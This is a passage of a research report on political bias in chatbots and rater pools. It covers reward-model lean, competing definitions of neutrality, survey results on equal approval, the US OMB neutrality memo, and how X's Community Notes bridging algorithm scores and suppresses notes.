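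Correcting one bias can also leave another in place or make it worse. When the researchers used the length method at its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens, but the chatbot used more Markdown formatting (such as headings and bullet points), which the raters also liked.

### What the developer has to know first

BA-DPO removes only biases that the developer has named and that software can detect. Length is easy to measure, but to remove a political bias, a developer would need a reliable way to mark an answer as, for example, left-leaning. The researchers did not test a political attribute.

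The developer also has to decide how much of the attribute is right. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if enough raters judge the same comparisons, their votes show how their biases differ, but not what those biases are. As with averaged scores, a developer can tell how far apart two camps are, but not which is closer to the truth.

By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute as common as it was in the original chatbot, so a chatbot that already leaned left would continue to do so. The developer can instead set a target, such as left-leaning answers half the time. Some people would consider that fair on questions of value, but on factual questions it would penalise true answers whenever the facts favoured one side more often.

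Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the common level of bias from a small set of judgements by people known to be unbiased. Such people are hard to find for political questions, but a developer could use questions with known answers instead. If raters from both camps preferred false left-leaning answers to true right-leaning ones more often than they preferred false right-leaning answers to true left-leaning ones, that would suggest a shared bias to the left. This method would work only if people were biased in the same way on questions with and without known answers.

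### A lean without partisan raters

Even a perfect correction for raters' biases might not produce a neutral model. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, 2024) trained reward models to separate true statements from false ones without using preference ratings, and the models still tended to favour the left.

To measure political lean, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. They first scored the statements with three publicly available reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. All three gave the left-leaning ones higher scores on average.

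They then trained their own reward models on four sets of facts and falsehoods: science questions, claims based on Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit common errors, and simple facts written by language models. For each set, they started from pretrained models of three sizes, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each one five times on different parts of the data. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and size, left-leaning statements scored higher on average than right-leaning ones. The lean was usually stronger in larger models.

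The direction varied by topic. Combining the overall and topic-specific effects in the paper gives the left a lead of about 0.23 points on labour unions and 0.07 on climate change. The right led by about 0.15 on the death penalty and 0.03 on taxes. (The points have no natural unit, so only their relative sizes mean anything.)

This pattern makes it hard to argue that the models had simply learned that the left is more often correct. If they had, one would expect an especially large gap on climate change, where some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus. But five other topics leaned further left, and the gap was widest on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values. The reward models trained on human preferences, however, did have their widest gap on climate change.

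Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that the training data contained political material. They searched for political keywords, checked the matches by hand, and found such material in about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others. They removed it before training, so it can't account for the result unless they missed some.

The other explanation was style. If false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more words like "not", a model could learn to give both lower scores. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model that looks only at sequences of up to three words. On the facts written by language models, it showed a political lean similar to that of the larger models, so style may be the cause there. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relation to those of the larger models.

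The pretrained models are therefore a likely source of the bias, since their training data included a great deal of political text before the researchers trained them on facts. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) likewise traces reward models' values to this earlier stage. The test statements may also have contributed, because a language model wrote both sides and may have made one sound more factual. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that generated statements can introduce their own biases.

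If a chatbot's left lean comes from pretraining, adding conservative raters until the lean disappears would put a new bias into the ratings to offset one that the original raters did not cause. It would also push the model to the right on every topic, including any on which it already leans right, as the model in this experiment did on the death penalty.

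## Arguments and surveys: whether the average of two sides is neutral

A developer who adds conservative raters to remove a chatbot's left lean needs a way to tell when the lean is gone. Supporters of balanced panels tend to say the result will be neutral, but they may mean any of four things by "neutral".

### Four targets for a balanced panel

The midpoint of opinion is the position halfway between the two camps. An answer has equal approval if both camps like it equally. Fair presentation means describing each camp's view in terms its members would accept. The remaining target is the answer the evidence supports, which may be that nobody knows yet.

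Suppose someone asks a chatbot what the unemployment rate was in a certain month. The official figure was 4 percent, but camp A thinks it was 5 percent and camp B thinks it was 9 percent. Someone else asks whether the state should execute murderers. The table shows roughly what the chatbot would say if it aimed at each target.

| Target | Unemployment rate | Death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of opinion | It was 7 percent | Execute only the worst murderers |
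| Equal approval | Perhaps that the figures are unclear | Whatever both sides turn out to like equally |
| Fair presentation | Some people think 5 percent, others 9 | The best case for each side |
| What the evidence supports | It was 4 percent | No verdict, but facts about deterrence, cost and wrongful convictions |

Only the bottom row gives the correct answer on unemployment. A developer who averages raters' own estimates gets the midpoint, while one who asks raters to score finished answers may get the answer that both sides approve of equally. Neither procedure uses the official figure unless the raters look it up.

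Evidence can't settle the debate over the death penalty, so the developer has to choose among the other targets. The midpoint is a strange choice because a few executions would not seem neutral to someone who thinks all executions are wrong or to someone who thinks every murderer deserves to die.

### A midpoint that moves

The midpoint also depends on who is on the panel and how extreme their views are. Suppose raters place themselves on a scale from 0 (no executions) to 10 (execution for every murder), and camp A averages 2 while camp B averages 9. An evenly split panel averages 5.5, and a panel with 70 percent of its raters from camp A averages 4.1. If everyone in camp B moved to 10, the even panel's average would rise to 6, although nothing about the death penalty had changed.

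The middle position can shift much further from one country to another. No member of the European Union may use the death penalty, so a position on it in the middle of American opinion would be extreme there. Two countries in a border dispute may have no middle position between them. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar on Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought over. In that research, language models gave different answers about which country the territory belongs to when asked in Armenian than when asked in Azerbaijani.

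Whether a compromise seems neutral can also change over time. In 1854, Congress let settlers in Kansas and Nebraska vote on whether to allow slavery. The law's supporters presented this as a compromise, but few people today would call it neutral.

A midpoint can move even when nobody changes their mind. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a poll question from 2021 about cancelling $10,000 of each borrower's federal student debt and one from 2023 about cancelling up to $20,000. The midpoint between the proposal and no cancellation was $5,000 in 2021 and $10,000 in 2023.

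A model's answers to questions of value can reasonably shift somewhat as political norms change. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who worked on the 2025 survey of perceived slant, hopes that companies will adjust their models as these norms change (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). But answers to factual questions, such as what the unemployment rate was in a past month, should not change with political norms.

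### Whether any answer can be neutral

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, since moderates hold a political position too. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, because silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral reflects particular values, such as tolerance and civility.

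They add that nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because judging it by its effects would require knowing those effects in advance, and judging it by its developer's intentions would require reading the developer's mind. The leanings of the training text and the raters are technical obstacles to neutrality. Chance is another, because a model chooses its words partly at random and can sometimes give a slanted answer even if it is balanced on average.

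The argument about moderates is a good reason not to train a chatbot towards centrist opinions, but it is a weak objection to a chatbot that describes several positions and recommends none. The argument about intentions shows only that neutrality is hard to certify. Fisher and colleagues allow that some narrower kinds of neutrality may be possible, and follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree.

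They therefore list eight ways to approximate neutrality. For a single answer, a chatbot can refuse, avoid the question by offering a related fact, present every reasonable viewpoint, or take a side and say so. Across many answers, a developer can treat all users alike, mirror each user's politics, or publish the system's known leanings. The eighth way is to offer users many chatbots with different leanings to compare.

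Refusing to answer may leave members of a minority ignorant of their rights. Avoiding a question about how much to spend on schools by stating their current share of the budget can look like endorsing that share. Presenting every viewpoint makes answers long and can give weak claims more credibility than they deserve.

The right choice also depends on the question, and someone has to sort the questions. Fisher and colleagues decided that a chatbot should answer plainly when asked about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead presented several viewpoints 69 percent of the time and avoided the question another 17 percent. For sincere questions about political conspiracy theories, however, they wanted the chatbot to present several viewpoints. A developer who sorted the questions differently would have called different answers biased. (GPT-4o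 classified the answers, and agreement in a small human check was only 75 percent.)

### Maximum equal approval

Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes a definition of neutrality that doesn't need a neutral point. Under this definition, a chatbot asked about a controversial topic should consider the answers that equal percentages of each side say fairly include their view, and give the one with the highest percentage. He calls this maximum equal approval and presents it as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutrality policy.

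To state it more exactly, let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' approval of an answer y. Some answers can be improved for one side at no cost to the other. The answers that can't be improved in this way form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The answer of maximum equal approval is then

y* = the answer on the Pareto frontier with the smallest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Stray and colleagues show that the two sides approve equally at exactly one point on the frontier if two conditions hold. Each side must like some answers more than the other side does, and the frontier must have no gaps. Along the frontier, one side's approval rises as the other's falls, so the two can be equal only once. Stray and colleagues expect few gaps because small changes in wording should shift approval only slightly.

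At that point, a developer gets the same result by minimising the gap in approval, minimising the ratio, or maximising the lower of the two scores (the max-min rule). When there are only a handful of answers to choose from, these methods can select different ones.

Insisting on equality can be wasteful. Suppose one answer scores 0.60 with both sides and another scores 0.80 with one side and 0.59 with the other. The definition selects the first answer, although the second would please one side much more and the other only slightly less.

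The case for equality rests on people's equal dignity, and Stray says explicitly that it doesn't assume their views have equal merit. Stray and colleagues add the practical argument that one source of information trusted by both sides is better for a democracy than a separate source for each. One objection is that treating unequal groups identically preserves the inequality between them. Stray and colleagues reply that the definition already gives a small group as much weight as a large one, that openly favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about which side has more power.

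Stray also considers and rejects training a chatbot to have no effect on anyone's opinions. Such a chatbot would have to hide good arguments and relevant facts, because those change people's minds.

On the most bitterly disputed questions, even the best answer may satisfy few people. Stray suggests that only 20 percent of each side might approve of an answer about whether the war in Gaza is a genocide.

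### What 7,434 Americans approved of

Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some strongly charged towards one side. They generated eight answers to every question, or 1,600 in all. Five were default answers, each from a different company's model. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three, which were one answer arguing for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

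Each participant stated a position on four issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated how much they agreed with seven statements about each answer, including "This AI response is fair", which produced 208,152 ratings. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement counts as 0, the middle option as 0.5, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1.

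| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side | Share of issues where it was the answer of maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
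| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

Grok's default answers show why equal approval alone is not enough. Liberals and conservatives approved of them about equally, but both groups preferred the balanced answers. The near-equal averages also hide differences between issues, since liberals approved more of Grok's answers on abortion and conservatives approved more of its answers on deportation.

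On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers reached 0.70 on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, but scored lower on abortion and healthcare. These scores show moderate approval, as the balanced answer's average falls a little short of "agree". That answer was the best of only eight candidates, so a better one may exist.

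The averages over all 20 issues are more reliable than the results for any one of them. On a single issue, each type of answer had about 186 raters, or roughly 90 on each side if opinion was evenly split, so small differences could be due to chance.

On average, participants' approval of the balanced answer was less than 10 percent lower than their approval of an answer that argued for their own side. The drop was larger among conservatives on abortion (26 percent) and liberals on cutting police budgets (14 percent). Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who object to hearing from the other side at all. One participant wrote that on school vouchers "There are not two sides". But GPT wrote the paragraph for each side, and paragraphs of similar length are not necessarily equally persuasive, so some conservatives may have disliked the case it made for them.

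Ratings of fairness fell by 2 percent at most on average, so people found a one-sided answer about as fair as a balanced one, as long as it favored their side. A developer who asked raters from only one camp whether answers were fair would miss much of the slant, which is a good reason to include raters from the other.

The survey also suggests that a developer should choose raters by their position on the issue rather than by party. Opinions on the death penalty and labour unions had little to do with the general liberal-conservative divide, and many participants held liberal positions on some issues and conservative ones on others. A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could therefore be lopsided on a particular question.

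### Whether approval from both sides brings accuracy

All 20 issues were questions of value. Stray and colleagues asked whether people favoured carbon taxes, for example, and deliberately did not ask whether the climate is changing. The survey therefore provides no evidence about how equal approval would work in a factual dispute.

They still expect it to encourage accuracy. People object to misleading arguments from the other side and to weak arguments for their own, so an answer that both sides approve of should contain few of either. Stray made a similar prediction in his earlier essay, provided the people in the dispute value accuracy. The researchers leave testing this to future work.

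In the experiments on news articles, liberals' and conservatives' average accuracy scores mostly rose and fell together, which is somewhat encouraging. When both sides can recognise the same errors, an inaccurate answer should lose approval from both.

The difficult case is when one camp is wrong. Suppose unemployment fell, but camp B's members sincerely believe it rose, and the two camps score three answers as follows.

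| Answer | Camp A | Camp B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment fell | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The figures are unclear | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Unemployment rose | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The answer that the two camps approve of most equally is that the figures are unclear, which is false. The true answer would have the smallest gap between the camps' scores only if camp B raised its score from 0.3 to more than 0.8. Good evidence, clearly explained, might raise the score part of the way, but by then camp B's members would largely have accepted the facts.

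Even if camp A cares a great deal about accuracy, that may not help. If its members score the unclear answer at 0.2, the gap is 0.4, still smaller than the true answer's gap of 0.6. A max-min rule would now choose the true answer, because its lower score is 0.3 and the unclear answer's is 0.2. Stray and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar results on their issues, where a well-liked balanced answer was usually available. On a factual question, the choice of method could determine whether the chatbot gives the true answer.

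Two findings count against the prediction. When Resnick and colleagues had raters search for evidence about political articles from Facebook, liberals and conservatives agreed with each other more, but their scores barely moved closer to the journalists'. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, ratings of approval, fairness and bias were so strongly correlated that the researchers think all three measured the same thing, ideologically motivated approval. They note that earlier studies of news found the same for perceived accuracy. If raters' sense of accuracy largely follows their approval, approval from both sides is weak evidence that an answer is accurate.

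False balance means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equals. In his essay *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall gives an example from February 2024, when someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Hall argues that a chatbot should lay out the perspectives when the evidence is mixed or values conflict, and should state the conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. He admits that deciding which questions are settled is extremely difficult.

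American broadcasting had a similar problem. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required radio and television stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Hall reports that critics commonly said many broadcasters avoided such issues instead, so that they would not have to give airtime to everyone with an opinion.

Stray and colleagues answer the charge of false balance by arguing that most real controversies involve values, and that most factual disputes are about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. They also argue against suppressing a view that many people hold, because a faction shut out of democratic processes is likely to attack democracy. Their reply is persuasive for disputes that involve values, such as the minimum wage, but less so for simple factual questions, such as last year's unemployment rate.

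A chatbot can include a view and still say that it is wrong, so the wording of the survey question matters. Stray originally proposed asking people whether an answer fairly represents their view among others. Members of Camp B could say yes to an answer that described their belief accurately and then explained why the official figures contradict it, but they would be less likely to say that they "approve" of it. Raters might not make this distinction in practice, since participants in the survey answered the two kinds of question similarly.

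The developer must also decide which views count as sides. Stray thinks a chatbot need not mention the flat-earth theory whenever someone asks about the shape of the earth, but should include it if the user believes it. Stray and colleagues suggest a method based on the size of each group. If a developer allows k sides in a population of n people, the method guarantees representation to any like-minded group of at least n/k people. With four sides, it would guarantee a place to a false belief held by a quarter of the public but not to a true one known only to a few specialists.

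### Perceived slant, coverage and even-handedness

Other researchers and companies have defined neutrality differently, and a model can do well by one definition and badly by another.

The survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured which party people thought an answer favoured. On 18 of the 30 questions, Harrison reports, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. An Alibaba model, for example, wrote that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Telling the models to be neutral changed Republicans' perceptions most, according to the Polarization Research Lab.

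People do not seem to want slanted answers, even ones that favour their own side. Hall writes that in the researchers' data, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that raters had judged unslanted. But an answer can avoid slant by saying very little. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal favours neither party and may satisfy nobody. Hall also acknowledges that an answer people consider neutral may be factually wrong, and the researchers plan to test questions where the facts are clear.

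Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many viewpoints an answer covers. They recruited 1,208 Americans, who wrote down their own views on some of 60 subjective questions, voted on one another's statements and rated how well eight models' answers represented them. Software grouped people who had voted alike. If a group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5, the answer covered that group's view, and

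coverage = number of viewpoints covered / number of viewpoints found

On gun control, for example, they found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only the 61 percent who wanted stricter laws and the 5 percent with a mixed position would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. If each viewpoint were weighted by the share of people who held it, the answer would score 0.66.

The models' average coverage was between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it would raise coverage to only 0.69. The models are much further from neutral when judged by coverage than by approval scores. One reason is that presenting two sides is often not enough. A balanced answer with one paragraph for each side of the gun debate could leave out several of the six groups.

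Adding another viewpoint to an answer never lowers its coverage, but it can lower equal approval if it annoys one side or makes the answer too long. Across seven models that appeared in both studies, those that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. Seven models are too few to rule out chance, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that a generic or centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority viewpoints.

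Their definition of a reasonable view would allow falsehoods, because it includes any position that a large part of the population accepts, as well as any with some inconclusive evidence behind it. In the unemployment example, an answer could achieve full coverage by reporting that some people think the rate is 5 percent and others think it is 9. Adding the correct figure would not improve the answer's score, because no group believed it. They avoided this problem by choosing questions that facts alone cannot answer.

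Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test without human raters. The company gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair written from opposed political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two responses were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick.

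Hall objects to companies using their own models as judges because a model may fail to detect a bias that it shares, and says that models' ratings often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Anthropic found that GPT-5's judgements of even-handedness matched Claude's 92 percent of the time, while people in a similar test agreed with each other 85 percent of the time. That makes favouritism towards Claude less likely, but the two companies' models could still share a bias.

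The test works best on questions of value. If one person asks for evidence that unemployment rose and another for evidence that it fell, an honest model should give one of them a much stronger case, and it would score lower for doing so. Anthropic partly addresses this in its broader guidelines by asking Claude to be factually accurate on every topic and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But the company has also trained its models to answer so that nobody could identify them as liberal or conservative, which is hard when only one party accepts the facts.

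The measures rank models differently. Hall reports that Americans in 2025 judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. Grok 4 scored near the top for even-handedness on Anthropic's test the same year, and a later version of Grok had almost equal approval from both sides in the 2026 survey. These results need not conflict, since the versions and questions differed, but a developer could choose the test that favors its product.

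### The US government's two principles

American federal agencies must now apply a standard of this kind when they buy language models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), memorandum M-26-04 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, implements an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. It contains two principles. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

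The memorandum lists truth as a separate principle, so neutrality can't substitute for it. It also doesn't require a midpoint, equal approval or equal space for each side. A developer who trains a model to report the official unemployment figure complies with both principles, even if the figure helps one party.

Checking compliance is harder, because the neutrality principle depends on what the developer intended, and Fisher and colleagues say no one can fully establish that. A model could also pick up a strong lean from its pretraining data or its raters without anyone intending it, and it is unclear whether that would violate the principle.

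OMB does not set a passing score for either principle. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user resources and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies may ask for more, including bias test results and benchmark scores for honesty and accuracy. Agencies must also be able to end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on applying the principles to its own purchases. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

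OMB's example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, much like Anthropic's test. An agency that asked only for those results would learn whether a model treated both sides alike, but not whether its answers were true.

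## Deployed systems: Community Notes and Wikipedia

Two large public systems already combine the work of people with opposed politics. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write Community Notes, which are short corrections to misleading posts. X shows the public only the notes that pass a bridging rule, a way of combining ratings that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. On Wikipedia, people with opposed views edit the same article and argue over its wording. Nobody designed either system to train chatbots, but both have produced years of public records about disputed claims.

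### How Community Notes scores a note

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading can write a note, which nearly always links to a source. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X counts these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. The scoring program has no information about anyone's party, so it estimates people's leanings from how they have rated notes in the past. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper named after the system's original title, give the formula:

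predicted rating = general level + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

The general level reflects how often people rate notes helpful overall, and a rater's generosity is how much more or less often that rater does so. Leanings are positive or negative numbers. The last term raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note lean the same way and lowers it if they lean opposite ways. The program looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings. The note's quality term is the part of its popularity that the other terms don't explain.

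In the 2022 version, X showed a note if its quality term was at least 0.40 and labelled it not helpful at −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) gives the same basic formula, but X has added a good deal to it. According to X's GitHub documentation (2025), the company runs several versions of the model on different sets of ratings, such as those from one group of countries or on one topic. A note must also meet a higher threshold if more people than expected call it incorrect. X waits at least 30 minutes before showing any note, and can wait up to three hours if a separate model predicts that the note will lose its helpful status.

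Community Notes also discards some raters. In the 2022 version, the program scored every note, dropped raters whose early ratings had agreed with the results less than 66 percent of the time, and scored the notes again. Together with a similar filter for people who had written poor notes, this removed about half the ratings. The filters protect against careless raters, but they can also exclude someone who is right when most others are wrong.

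### Two notes with the same approval

Suppose the general level is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and the program has assigned a leaning of +1 to camp A's members and −1 to camp B's. Two notes each receive 20 ratings, 16 of them "helpful".

| | Helpful ratings from camp A | Helpful ratings from camp B | Overall approval | Note's leaning | Note's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
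| Second note | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0 | 0.6 |

For the first note, the formula has to give 1 for camp A and 0 for camp B:

0.2 + quality + leaning = 1

0.2 + quality − leaning = 0

Adding the two lines gives a quality of 0.3, so the note stays hidden. The second note is equally popular with both camps, so its leaning is 0 and its quality is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is high enough for it to appear.

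In this simplified version, a note's quality score is the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus the general level. The number of raters in each camp doesn't affect this score, so camp A couldn't get the first note shown by sending another thousand supporters. But the rule doesn't strictly require both camps to approve. A note that everyone in camp A and 40 percent of camp B found helpful would score 0.5 and appear, whereas a max-min rule would judge it by the 40 percent alone.

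The real program also penalises large values, and the penalty on quality is five times the penalty on leanings. If the program applies the penalties once per rating, the two scores fall to about 0.25 and 0.52, but the outcome is the same. The penalties matter more when only one camp has voted. If 16 of 20 raters from camp A like a note and nobody from camp B has rated it, the votes can't show whether the note is good or merely suits camp A. The program attributes most of the approval to leaning and gives the note a quality of only about 0.1.

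Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared the leanings that the program finds with other estimates of users' politics in 13 countries and found that the leanings matched the main political divide in each. In the United States, about 95 percent of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a leaning of one sign, and about 95 percent of those on posts by Democratic members had the opposite sign.

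### Whether the displayed notes are any good

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested notes on random samples of its users. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw a misleading post with a note selected by the bridging rule were 41 percent less likely to agree with the post than people who saw it alone. Notes selected by a simpler rule, which required 84 percent of raters to call a note helpful, reduced agreement by 22 percent. Republicans found the bridging rule's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than the comparison notes, and Democrats about three points more.

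The team used that survey to choose between several algorithms, so the 41 percent figure probably overstates the chosen algorithm's effect. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26 percent, though that survey included some notes that had scored too low to be shown publicly. In an experiment on the live site, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost the posts than people from whom Twitter hid the notes.

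These results show that notes change people's minds, but a persuasive false note could do that too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite independent research on accuracy that found high agreement between displayed notes and professional fact-checkers, and another study that found credible sources in notes about COVID-19 vaccines. This is good evidence that the notes that appear are accurate, although, as in the laboratory studies of crowds, the fact-checkers may have leanings of their own.

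In the surveys, seeing a note made people less likely to agree with a post's main claim but had no significant effect on whether they called the post "accurate". Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people call a post "accurate" when it gets a fact wrong but expresses what they see as a larger truth. Developers writing rating guidelines would probably get better labels by asking raters about specific claims.

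### Notes that never appear

Most notes never reach the public. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined all 1.9 million notes written by March 2025. Among those that called a post misleading, 12 percent reached helpful status, 3 percent were voted unhelpful, and 85 percent never received either status. In early 2025, half of the helpful notes appeared more than 15 hours after the original post. A study of 237,180 repost chains, described in Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026), found that notes reduce sharing once they appear but often miss a post's most viral stage.

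The rule works worst on the topics most relevant to this report. In the periods around four recent elections, notes about those elections succeeded less often than notes in general.

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

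Notes about scams and impersonation, on which the parties have little reason to disagree, succeeded 39 percent of the time. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system under-moderates divisive content by design. This doesn't quite follow from the percentages alone, because divisive posts may also attract more bad notes.

Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours over several American elections, describes cases in which few or no proposed notes passed in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (Agents of Influence). When influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, the Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement all disputed it, and fact-checkers quickly wrote it up. Contributors submitted notes, but none passed. People also proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts falsely claiming that James Talarico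 had been in a mental institution, and about 2 percent had passed when she checked. She also found that raters often reject notes that add wider context and prefer a narrow reply to the specific claim.

If one camp rejects a well-supported fact, Community Notes usually doesn't publish a note stating it. That failure is safer than publishing a falsehood, but a chatbot trained to maximise a bridging score would usually still have to give the user some answer.

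### Why an even-handed rule can give lopsided results

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes*, found that notes had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. They found no meaningful surplus of Republicans on X to explain the difference. The data covered English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*.

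A bridging rule requires agreement on each note but does not equalise the number of notes each party receives. Suppose Republicans post 40 misleading claims and Democrats post 20, and raters from both camps agree that half of each party's claims need notes. Then 20 Republican posts and 10 Democratic ones get notes, even though every rater has judged fairly. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues made a similar argument about account suspensions in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), using data on 9,000 politically active Twitter users. A chatbot trained on fair ratings might likewise correct one party's supporters more often than the other's.

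Renault and colleagues go further and say that political bias among raters cannot explain the difference. Their finding makes bias a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, partly because raters only see notes that someone has chosen to write. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's American data, 58 percent of the posts with a proposed note came from right-leaning accounts. Notes succeeded on 12.9 percent of those posts, compared with 8.3 percent of the left-leaning ones. Together these figures imply about 2.1 right-leaning posts with a successful note for every left-leaning one, close to the published ratio. A factor of about 1.4 comes from which posts people chose to write notes on, and about 1.55 from how often the notes succeeded.

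Right-leaning accounts might attract more notes because they post more falsehoods or because note writers watch them more closely. The difference in success rates also has several possible causes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that their data exclude deleted posts, and left-leaning users may be quicker to delete a post after it receives a note.

One camp may also be more willing than the other to accept corrections of its own side. In the simplified example, suppose the opposing camp fully supports a good note. If 40 percent of conservatives accept such a note about a Republican, it scores 0.5 and appears. If only 10 percent of liberals accept an equally good note about a Democrat, it scores 0.35 and stays hidden. The camp that is more honest about its own side would then have more corrections published about it. These studies don't show that this happens, but a bridging rule would not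 prevent it.

### Voting a note down

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, reports that contributors in both camps tend to judge opponents' posts harshly and rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. The formula can correct for this bias when it is consistent, because the bias then shows up in the contributors' estimated leanings. A campaign against a particular note is harder to correct for.

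Blocking a note is easier than getting one published. In the worked example, 11 more "not helpful" ratings from camp B would cut that camp's approval of the second note from 80 to 38 percent and the note's quality term from 0.6 to 0.39, just below the threshold for publication. Camp A could never get the first note published without help from camp B.

Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes an apparently successful campaign against a note. The note, which refuted a post about Jacqueline Kennedy, reached helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and about a day later the note had lost that status. Researchers found at least twenty other such appeals. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, since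 displayed notes often lose support anyway. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that once a note appears, support rises among like-minded raters and falls among the others, and that the split is much wider for notes that later disappear.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated datasets. The system failed completely when bad raters made up between 5 and 20 percent of all raters, depending on how polarised the others were. Coordinated raters could suppress every good note on the side they targeted and leave other notes almost untouched, which would make the attack hard to notice. Real attackers may be less disciplined than simulated ones, and X's additional checks are meant to catch some of them.

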